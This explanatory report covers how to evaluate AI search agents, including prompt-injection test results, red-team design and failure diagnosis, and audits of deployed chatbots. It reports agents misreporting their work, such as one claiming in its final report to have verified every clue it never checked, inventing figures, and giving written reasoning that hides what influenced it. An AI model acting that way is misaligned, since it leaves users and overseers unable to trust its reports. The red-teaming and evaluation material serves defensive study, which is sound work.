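(probability that manipulated pages reach the agent) × (attack success rate when they do).

Suppose the tenants' advice service handles 1,000 questions a month, and manipulated pages appear in the search results for 20 of them (2%). Gemini 3 Flash recommended the fake brand in 43.9% of SearchGEO's legal cases. If the same rate applied here, about nine tenants a month, or 0.9%, would get a corrupted answer. A second agent that is never misled but rejects legitimate sources on 5% of the other 980 questions would fail 49 tenants. The second agent is better only if a corrupted answer does more than about five and a half times as much harm as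 a false rejection.

The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has a good general estimate of the real one. In the closest measurement, Dong and colleagues found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked search results (4.3%) came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. Most such sites exist to attract advertising, not to deceive agents. In a separate check on 1,000 health questions, the testers made no deliberate attack, but turning on search still changed a small model's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. Auditors have also found propaganda in the answers of deployed products, so some manipulated pages do influence the answers users receive.

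The probability also varies by question, because attackers concentrate on answers that make them money. Someone looking for a firm to fight an eviction is a more likely target than someone asking how long a notice period is, so the advice service should estimate the risk for each kind of question. It could save the search results for a few hundred real questions and have an adviser look for manipulated pages, though the adviser would probably miss the most convincing ones.

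### Prompt-injection results from developers

Developers publish much more about injected instructions than about false evidence. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The test uses 1,130 attacks that people had devised against leading models, including attempts to steal private data and make unauthorised payments. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers succeeded more often against smaller versions of GPT-5.6, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

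Anthropic also tested models that controlled a web browser. Professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. Greater capability evidently does not always make a model more resistant to attack. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which screen incoming content and block dangerous actions, no attack on Opus 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card.

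This is rapid progress, although OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported. But these tests only check whether an agent obeys a planted command. Blocking dangerous actions won't help the parent if the agent reads a fake crash test and recommends the wrong seat, because recommending a seat is what the parent asked it to do.

### Why fixed attacks are too easy

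A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing agents but tends to make them look safer than they are. Developers can train their models to resist known attacks, while a real attacker who fails can change the page and try again. Anthropic stopped using one public set because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Opus 4.8 was released during that period, but the professional attackers still succeeded against it in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios when it had no extra safeguards.

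An attacker that learns from practice can still be out of date when it is tested on newer models. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. It had practised on an earlier set of models, so some of the drop may be because Opus 5 was unfamiliar to it. SafeSearch also suggests that the choice of practice target matters. Pages selected because they misled GPT-5-mini had consistently higher success rates than pages that misled only the weaker Qwen3-8B.

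Adaptive tests can overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually can't see the system and risks detection with each try. A seller of car seats may be an exception, since anyone can ask a public search agent for a recommendation, edit a web page and ask again.

### Designing a red-team for a particular use

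Red-teaming means testing a system under hostile or adverse conditions to find its failures. A red team should choose the attacks that do the most damage, unlike Rabanser and colleagues' tests, in which tools failed at random. In *ProofAgent Harness*, which describes a company's testing tool, Bousetouane (2026) suggests having experts define the scenarios and scoring rules in advance and letting software run the trials. For the tenants' advice service, the experts would be its advisers.

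The advisers should first identify who would gain from a wrong answer, such as a bogus legal-help firm seeking customers or a fraudster seeking deposits. They should then work out what each attacker can do. A bogus firm can publish pages, invent reviews and post in forums, but it can't alter the government's website. If the test gives attackers powers they don't have, the service may spend money on the wrong defence.

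The questions should come from tenants' real requests, with extra ones on topics where attackers have the most to gain or where few good pages exist to contradict them. Each question needs a clean run, as in SearchGEO, to show what the agent says without interference. Some clean runs should include legitimate but unfamiliar sources, such as a new local charity, to measure how often the agent wrongly rejects them. The attacker should also be able to place pages in the results of likely follow-up searches. The tests should run in a sandbox, because fake pages on the live web could mislead real tenants.

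The service must also decide when to stop, because attacks succeed much more often with more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last figure would be over 99%. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, so the service can't calculate the success rate for many attempts from the rate for one.

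For the same reason, it should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the coding tests, only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each. If an attack works one time in 100, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of exposing the weakness, while 200 attempts have an 87% chance.

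A reasonable rule is to fix the number of attempts per scenario before the test, let the attacker revise its pages after each failure, and stop work on a scenario when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. Testers who also want to estimate the success rate per attempt would have to use all the attempts. The service should also decide beforehand which results would delay the launch, so that nobody is tempted to explain away a bad result. After fixing a weakness, it should test the agent on scenarios that the developers haven't seen, because an agent that has learned to reject one fake law firm can still recommend another.

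## How is the cause of a wrong answer found?

Suppose the law used to require landlords to give two months' notice, but requires four months for any notice sent since 1 October. A tenant writes to the advice service: "My landlord emailed me on 6 October telling me to leave by 10 December. Is that allowed?" The agent wrongly replies that the notice is valid, so the tenant may give up a home they are entitled to stay in.

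A benchmark would record this as one wrong answer. At least five faults could have produced it, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | What the trajectory would show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad planning | The agent never set out to check whether the rules had changed | Better instructions |
| Missed evidence | It looked for changes, but no page about them came up | A better search tool |
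| Ignored evidence | It opened a page announcing the new rule and didn't use it | Cleaner notes for the model to work from |
| Unsupported synthesis | No page it opened gave a notice period for this kind of tenancy, but it stated one | A check of each claim against its source |
| Failure to abstain | It found pages that disagreed and picked one without saying so | A rule for passing such cases to an adviser |

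An evaluator looks for the cause by reading the trajectory, deciding which step went wrong, and rerunning the agent from that step with the mistake corrected. This is slow, and reviewers often disagree about which step caused the wrong answer. Studies of many failures suggest that agents often have the evidence they need and don't use it, although most of the models in those studies date from 2025.

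### Right answers can come from faulty searches

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on 465 questions, mostly from GAIA and BrowseComp, producing 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into stretches of work with a single aim, such as checking a source. Language models flagged possible errors, and experts checked them. A stretch counted as an error only if it committed the agent to a mistaken or unsupported claim that affected its route to the answer, so ordinary dead ends didn't count.

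At least one error occurred in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful runs. Since 67.7% of all runs contained an error, about half of all runs must have succeeded. Roughly 18% of all runs therefore reached the right answer despite containing an error.

In one of these runs, the agent had to find the title of a history student's essay. One clue was that the author later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that it had found a historian who matched, but the trajectory contained no supporting searches by the helper. The main agent accepted the claim and stated in its final report that it had verified every clue. The title was right, but a reader would have trusted checks that the trajectory doesn't contain.

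*SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 100 trajectories in which the quality of the search didn't match the result. Some agents reached the right answer through near-duplicate searches or prior knowledge, while others ran well-organised searches for the wrong target. Evaluators should therefore examine some successful runs as well as failures.

### Finding the decisive step

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal one, then letting the agent continue, would turn failure into success. Taken literally, this definition can place the blame too early, because a perfect plan at step 1 would prevent most failures even when the actual plan was reasonable.

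*SearchAuditor* (2026) uses a more practical rule, marking the earliest point at which the path to failure became established. The marked step must be something the agent did. For example, if the search tool returned an outdated page, the reviewer marks the step where the agent accepted it.

Here is the trajectory for the tenant's question:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Planned to find the minimum notice period and whether a landlord can give notice by email |
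| 2 | Searched for notice periods and opened a housing charity's guide, dated March, that said two months |
| 3 | Recorded two months as the current rule |
| 4 | Searched for rules on email and opened a government page, which allowed email and had a banner announcing the four-month rule |
| 5 | Recorded that email was allowed, without mentioning the banner |
| 6 | Worked out that the landlord had given more than two months, and told the tenant that the notice was valid |

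Two advisers reasonably mark different steps as the cause. One marks step 3, because the agent accepted an old guide without checking for changes. The other marks step 5, because the agent overlooked the banner.

Such disagreements are common. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed another team's labels for 29 failed GAIA runs and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of those runs, the agent had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have contained its own decisive mistake. In seven, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step.

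Two advisers should therefore label the same sample of failures independently before anyone labels the rest. They can measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often they agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If they choose the same fault for 40 of 50 failures, and chance alone would give 25% agreement, κ is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.73. A much lower figure would suggest that they need clearer definitions of the faults.

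Language models can't yet reliably find the cause of a wrong answer on their own. Wang and colleagues gave several of them 1,000 trajectories that contained errors. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a purpose-built auditing method, found the first error in 24.1% of the trajectories, compared with 11.3% for the same model with a simple prompt. In one case, the agent settled too early on the wrong snooker match, then used a fact about the winner to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most of the simpler auditing set-ups flagged the mix-up between the players but missed the earlier choice of match.

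### Testing the diagnosis

The advisers' labels are only hypotheses. To test one, the service restores the agent to its state just before the suspect step, corrects that step and lets the agent continue.

The correction must not give away the answer. If the service wrote "the notice period is now four months" into step 3, the agent would probably succeed whatever the original cause. "This guide dates from March, so check whether the rule has changed" is a fairer test. The service also needs reruns with no correction, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. Suppose it runs each version ten times:

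| Step and correction | Right answers without the correction | Right answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: use a more detailed search query | 2 | 3 |
| Step 3: note the guide's date and check for changes | 1 | 8 |
| Step 5: record every rule on the page that affects the tenant | 1 | 9 |

The search query made little difference, while correcting either step 3 or step 5 usually fixed the answer. Step 3 is decisive because it came earlier. The service should still address both weaknesses, since another tenant's question might lead the agent to an old guide or a banner, but not both. Ma and colleagues also found that any one of several corrections could repair the same failure.

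They ran this kind of test automatically on a team of agents, with three reruns for each diagnosis. On GAIA's easiest questions, 27.5% of the corrected reruns succeeded, compared with 17.6% on two harder sets. Asking the system to criticise and revise its work at the end repaired none of the 26 failures in one of the harder sets, so it matters where the correction is made.

The reruns also exposed some wrong diagnoses. In one, the agent was thought to have failed to find a file that it had already opened. But 58% to 67% of the tests on the harder sets were inconclusive, often because the agent didn't or couldn't carry out the correction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for doing so. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, their corrections solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

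A diagnosis counted as supported if at least two of its three reruns succeeded. If an agent would succeed on a share q of reruns without any correction, a worthless correction passes this test with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which is 22% when q is 0.3. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule: a step is responsible if any of several corrections leads to success. With the same q and three worthless corrections, the chance of a false positive would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

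### Turning a failure into new tests

Once the service has confirmed a cause, it can save the pages the agent saw and add the tenant's question to its test set. A developer could correct the answer to that one question without fixing the weakness behind it, so the advisers should also write variants about other recent rule changes, with the announcement in different places on the page.

The variants should also include cases where the old rule still applies, such as a notice sent on 28 September. Otherwise an agent that always said "four months" would pass. As in red-teaming, the service should hide some of the variants from the developers.

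### Do agents lack evidence or fail to use it?

*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark designed to separate these two problems. Its 200 questions, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", are short and contain no clues about the route to the answer. The agent searches an altered copy of Wikipedia that hides the direct answer. In this example, it has to go from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. Each new name appears only after the agent has opened the previous person's page.

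The benchmark can therefore record which links the agent found. If a link is missing, the software tests whether the model can supply that fact from memory. An LLM judge checks whether the pages the agent opened support the answer in another way. Song and colleagues then give separate F1 scores for using evidence when the agent has enough of it, and for declining to answer when it doesn't.

| Model | Right answers | Had enough evidence | Use of evidence (F1) | Declining (F1) |
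|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 71.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 79.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 74.0% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.5% | 72.5% | 24.2% | 6.6% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 had the same accuracy, but Grok-4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked evidence. Qwen3-235B had enough evidence slightly more often than o3-Pro, the top scorer of the 25 models, but gave fewer than half as many right answers. A better search tool would therefore probably not help Qwen3-235B much.

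Song and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is synthesis, which means turning evidence into an answer. GPT-5's results support this. It failed on at least 28.5% of all questions despite having enough evidence, and on at most 21% because it lacked evidence. This holds even if it had enough evidence for every question it got right.

For o3-Pro, the same calculation gives between 15% and 29%, which is inconclusive. Two finer measures point to synthesis. In 22% of the questions for which o3-Pro had enough evidence, it failed to use a fact it could state when asked directly. In another 25%, it could answer from the relevant evidence alone but not when that evidence was mixed with its other search results. If these cases don't overlap, they make up about a third of all the questions, out of the 44% that o3-Pro got wrong.

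Song and colleagues report that, on average across the 25 models, forgetting was more common than distraction by clutter. But forgetting wasn't more common in any of the five most accurate models, and in four of them clutter was the bigger problem. Developers of strong agents might therefore gain more from giving the model tidier notes than from repeating information it already has.

The measure of "enough evidence" isn't perfect. By that measure, GPT-OSS-120B had enough evidence for only 16% of the questions, but it answered 24% correctly, so at least a third of its right answers must have come from guesses or from knowledge that the measure missed. The models also had only 32,000 tokens of working space and 40 tool calls, far less than many current agents have. Still, the result is consistent with the low use of retrieved evidence in the LiveBrowseComp study.

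### How errors start and spread

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, sort errors with a scheme called PING, which has four types:

- Propagation: a later step builds on an earlier false or invented claim.
- Intent: the plan misreads the request or drops part of it.
- Noise-induced: the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
- Grounding: the agent states something its sources don't support, or cites the wrong source.

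They tested six deep research agents on 100 requests. Two other agents had made especially many errors on 75 of these, and the remaining 25 had no answer, so the error rates are higher than ordinary users should expect. Depending on the agent, 22% to 32% of claims had grounding errors. The share of the user's requirements that an agent never addressed varied more, from 4% for OpenAI's product to 28% for an open-source agent from Salesforce.

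Fifty of the requests required the agent to give a short answer or say that there was none. Salesforce's agent scored highest, at 40%, by correctly rejecting 20 of the 25 unanswerable requests, but it answered none of the other 25. OpenAI's product was more useful despite its lower total, because it scored 28% on both kinds.

Zhan and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of planned actions were propagation errors. But when they also traced how false claims led to further false claims, more than 57% of the original errors in Gemini's and OpenAI's trajectories came in the first third. This is a reason to check an agent's early conclusions, although some concentration at the start is expected because an early error has more later steps to affect.

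Two people labelled about 8,800 items from 20 trajectories to check the software, with a kappa of 0.83. The team then used those labels to improve the software, so its eventual agreement with the labels is not an independent test.

In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) studied longer searches by newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol. They ran 16 models on 100 tasks and had an LLM judge check each part of every answer against the pages the agent cited. Two more judges then read the trajectories and flagged 6,545 rounds of searching or reading. Of these, 3,664 had content related to a wrong part of the answer. In 46.5% of the runs with at least one such round, the earliest was among the first five rounds.

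Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that these agents went wrong early. A flagged round may contain a good page that the final answer contradicts, like the government page in the tenant's case. In a separate check, reviewers looked for steps where an agent committed itself to a mistake and found none, although the software had raised 349 flags.

The links are still useful for deciding what to read. People confirmed that 311 of the 317 links did connect a round to an incorrect part of the answer. However, about a third of the incorrect parts had no link, and for those a reviewer would have to search the whole trajectory.

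### Failure counts depend on the categories

OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, analysed about 1,000 reports. The team's benchmark, FINDER, has 100 research tasks, and its classification scheme has 14 kinds of failure. These were the most common:

| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Inventing content | 19.0% |
| Gathering too little information | 16.3% |
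| Shallow analysis | 11.1% |
| Departing from the requested content or format | 10.7% |
| Misunderstanding the request | 10.6% |
| Failing to verify information | 8.7% |
| Sticking to a plan that isn't working | 5.6% |
| Seven other kinds | 18.1% |

These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't mean that 19% of reports contained invented content. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes an agent that claimed a fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although no such figure is public.

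The OPPO team counts inventions like this as writing failures, the largest of its three broad groups, with 39% of the total. But the problem may start before the writing stage. The Decoder also describes agents that can't get into a database, don't change their plan, and fill the gap with invented material. A reviewer looking for the decisive step might classify that as a planning failure. The OPPO team also found that invented content tended to occur alongside poor information gathering.

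Definitions affect the other studies' results too. Wang and colleagues found errors in 60.5% of the stretches where agents made decisions and only 2.9% of those where they searched. Part of this gap comes from their rule that a failed search is not in itself an error. Percentages from different classification schemes therefore can't be compared directly. The advice service should choose categories that match changes it could make, then keep them fixed so it can see whether each kind of failure becomes rarer.

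### What the trajectory leaves out

A trajectory reliably records which pages the agent opened, but the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it gave its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options in a multiple-choice question. The models changed their answers, but their written reasoning didn't reflect the influence of the suggestion or the reordering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning after they have settled on an answer. It also cites work suggesting that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task, as it may often do in long searches.

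Rerunning the agent can also help find the cause of a wrong answer. If the service corrects the note in step 3 and the agent still tells the tenant that the notice is valid, that note probably didn't determine the answer.

Many buyers can't run such tests because commercial products rarely provide full trajectories. Even a complete message log may not be enough, since Ma and colleagues needed saved copies of the agent's state to restart it partway through. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt trajectories from what the products displayed on their web pages, but Grok didn't display its planning, so they couldn't measure its intent or propagation errors.

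The advice service could still test the agent from outside by pasting the government page into the tenant's question and asking again several times. If the agent now gives the right answer, it probably failed to find the page before or missed the banner during a long search. If it still says that the notice is valid, it is probably misreading the page. Adding the charity's old guide would then test whether the agent can tell which of two conflicting sources is current.

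## What do audits of deployed products and studies of their users find?

Most buyers can't see a deployed agent's trajectories, but anyone can ask it questions and grade the answers. Audits do this for public products, usually without the company's help. User studies also measure what people do with the answers, such as whether a parent stops using a car seat.

In 2025, the largest audit found significant faults in almost half of chatbots' answers about the news. Results from 2026 are more mixed, and in one test chatbots challenged foreign propaganda more reliably than search engines did. The evidence about users is less encouraging. In a large randomised study, people who used a chatbot for help with a medical problem did no better than people who used their own methods, although the chatbots did well when tested without users. That study used models from 2024, only one of which could search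 the web.

Most of the products below are chatbots or search summaries that answer within seconds or minutes. Deep research agents take longer and read more, so they may do better or worse.

### The news audits of 2025

The best-known audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

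An answer could get every fact right and still count toward the 45%, for example by crediting the wrong source, so the figure is not the share of answers that got the news wrong. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each product supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The journalists had a stake in the result, because public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. When the BBC published a smaller study earlier that year, The Decoder suggested adding independent reviewers and measuring how often people make similar mistakes. Both suggestions also apply to the larger study.

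NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period they gained web search and stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts every answer into one of three categories, so we can work out the third from the other two:

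| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the false claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave 14 more correct answers per 100 questions than the 2024 versions, but also 17 more false ones. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, this was an improvement only if a false answer does less than about 82% as much harm as a correct one does good. For most high-stakes questions, a false answer does more harm than that, so the 2024 chatbots would have been the better choice.

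### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's fact-checkers marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found mixed results. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions.

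Chatbots repeatedly presented old rules or figures as current, which would matter a great deal to someone seeking advice. They also repeatedly gave a single answer to questions whose answer differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, an equally serious fault for such a user. For example, a tenant in Glasgow could easily get an accurate account of English housing law instead of Scottish law. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether.

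Ten weeks of daily testing produces about 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. Like repeated benchmark runs, this is good evidence of how stable those answers are, but only weak evidence of a chatbot's general accuracy. A change from one day to the next could have several causes, such as a new web page, a product update, or chance.

Publishing a fact check doesn't always stop chatbots from getting a claim wrong. In August 2026, Full Fact listed false claims that chatbots had got wrong before it published a fact check, and others that they got wrong afterwards.

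### Propaganda, and a comparison with search engines

In mid-July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard compared search engines with six chatbots that had web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. One question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled.

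NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) counted an answer as a debunk if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of these counted as muddled, and one that did none counted as a complete failure. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the false story.

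In an NPR test, chatbots debunked foreign propaganda stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (6.7%) and 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%) failed to challenge the story at all.

The difference is encouraging but less certain than it looks. All 300 results concern the same 15 stories, so they aren't 300 independent tests. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If Yandex produced 12 of the 18 search failures, the other three engines failed exactly as often as the chatbots did. But the test was generous to search engines, because a page with one accurate link and nine false ones would pass, even though someone who read only the top result could be misled.

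About 33 chatbot answers were muddled. In one, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it; the source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so a reader in a hurry would probably believe the story.

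The summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed on most of the questions where they appeared. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

Other audits used different definitions of failure, and their figures can't be compared directly:

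- Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from Russian outlets under EU sanctions, such as RT and Sputnik. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This shows that the chatbots will supply such material on request. It doesn't show how often they use it to answer an ordinary question.
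- In August 2026, Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason for the gap was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer. A refusal withholds the truth, but it doesn't do the same harm as repeating a falsehood.
- The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Its finding that 90% of answers about elections failed covers accuracy, bias and choice of sources together. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) notes.

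### One claim in nine, or almost half?

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, reach more than two billion people. Two audits checked whether the pages cited in AI Overviews support the claims made there. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11.0% of claims were unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at about 43% for health questions.

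| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 16 to 18 September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 of which produced an overview | 3,611 health questions, 3,481 of which produced an overview |
| Compared each claim with | Every page the overview cited | The pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast, which matched people on 98 of 100 verdicts | HallOumi, a small specialised model, which matched people on 81 of 100 |
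| Unsupported | 11.0% of 98,020 claims | 43.3% of 12,175 cited statements, after correcting for the checker's errors |

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two audits arose because their questions were harder, and they also mention that the audits used different checkers. Difficulty probably explains little of the gap, because before the correction their checker accepted 52% of statements on the simplest questions and 46% on the most complex. The subject doesn't explain it either, because health had the highest support rate of any topic in the other audit, at almost 95%, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

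The third row of the table may matter more. A claim passed the first audit if any page in the overview's list of sources supported it, but in the second the supporting page had to be cited for that specific claim. An overview can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. The second test is more relevant to the parent, since a reader who wants to check a sentence will open the link beside it. The checker also adds uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the second audit's support rate runs from 45% to 69%.

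The one-in-nine figure may be too high. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the software read them. Still, the average overview contained about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews had at least one claim that no cited page supported. In 2.7% of cases a cited page directly contradicted the claim, which a reader who sees only the overview can't detect.

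### How well the audits answer their critics

Critics often object that audits go out of date quickly, use unusually hard questions, and don't measure how well people would do without AI. At least one of these objections applies to every audit described so far.

| Audit | Repeated over time? | Ordinary questions? | Compared with an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Yes, it followed an earlier BBC study | Yes, about the news | No |
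| Full Fact | Yes, daily, with further reports planned | Partly | No |
| NPR and NewsGuard | No | No, all about false stories | Yes, search engines |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, daily for 40 days | Yes, but half were about sport | Only on the quality of sources |
| Agnoli and colleagues | No | Partly, many were long and detailed | Only on the quality of sources |

Products can change within weeks of an audit, sometimes because of it. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that had drawn faulty answers, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its answers too. Repeating those questions would then show an improvement even if the underlying weakness remained. Full Fact publishes its questions with its benchmark answers, so a chatbot with web search could eventually find them. Repeated audits therefore need some new questions in each round, along with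 some old ones to show the trend.

Hard questions help find faults but don't show how often users encounter them. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the use of leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that some real users write them. That is a good reason to include them, but the average failure rate across all prompts is not the rate for users who ask innocently.

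For anyone deciding whether to use these tools, the most serious gap is the lack of comparison with the alternatives. A tenant who doesn't ask a chatbot may ask a friend or search the web, and either could be wrong. Of the five tests, only NPR's measures how often an alternative fails, and the alternative did worse.

### Search tools in medicine

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, because a cited page can support incorrect medical advice. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, each with its own list of things a good answer should and shouldn't say. In earlier tests, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more often than doctors agreed with one another.

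The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions rather than false statements. The completeness score was low partly because the overviews averaged 283 words and the criteria were designed for longer answers. In emergencies, the overviews directed people to urgent care in 94.9% of 413 cases and failed to do so in about 21.

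For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews made at least one such claim in 22.2% of these cases. That is about 458 overviews, or 13% of all those graded, though the other questions had no such criterion.

Grading errors could have inflated this figure. If GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 2% of such criteria, it would mark almost 10% of harmless overviews as harmful on questions with five such criteria. Doctors should recheck a sample of the flagged answers before anyone treats 22.2% as a precise rate. The study also didn't grade the ordinary search results for accuracy, so it can't show that people would be safer without the overviews, although Agnoli and colleagues suggest hiding or ignoring them.

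Surprisingly, accuracy had almost no relationship with citation support. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness together, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. Gemini may write much of the answer from memory and add the sources afterwards, but the data can't confirm this. Overviews about high-risk questions were the most likely to cite nothing (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones).

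Medical researchers, by contrast, need to find all the relevant studies. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, took 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its thorough searches of medical evidence. In July 2026 they put the reviews' questions to three chatbots with web search, four times each as a patient, a clinician and a researcher. They counted how many of the studies in the matching review each answer cited.

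| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Share of Cochrane's studies found | Overlap between repeated answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 0.56 |

The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the prompt told the chatbots not to use existing reviews, while a patient could open the Cochrane review. The prompt also asked for individual studies but didn't ask for all of them. The reviews included an average of 22 studies, so Gemini's short lists could not have covered most of them. Liu and colleagues also used the ordinary chat mode rather than the products' deep research modes.

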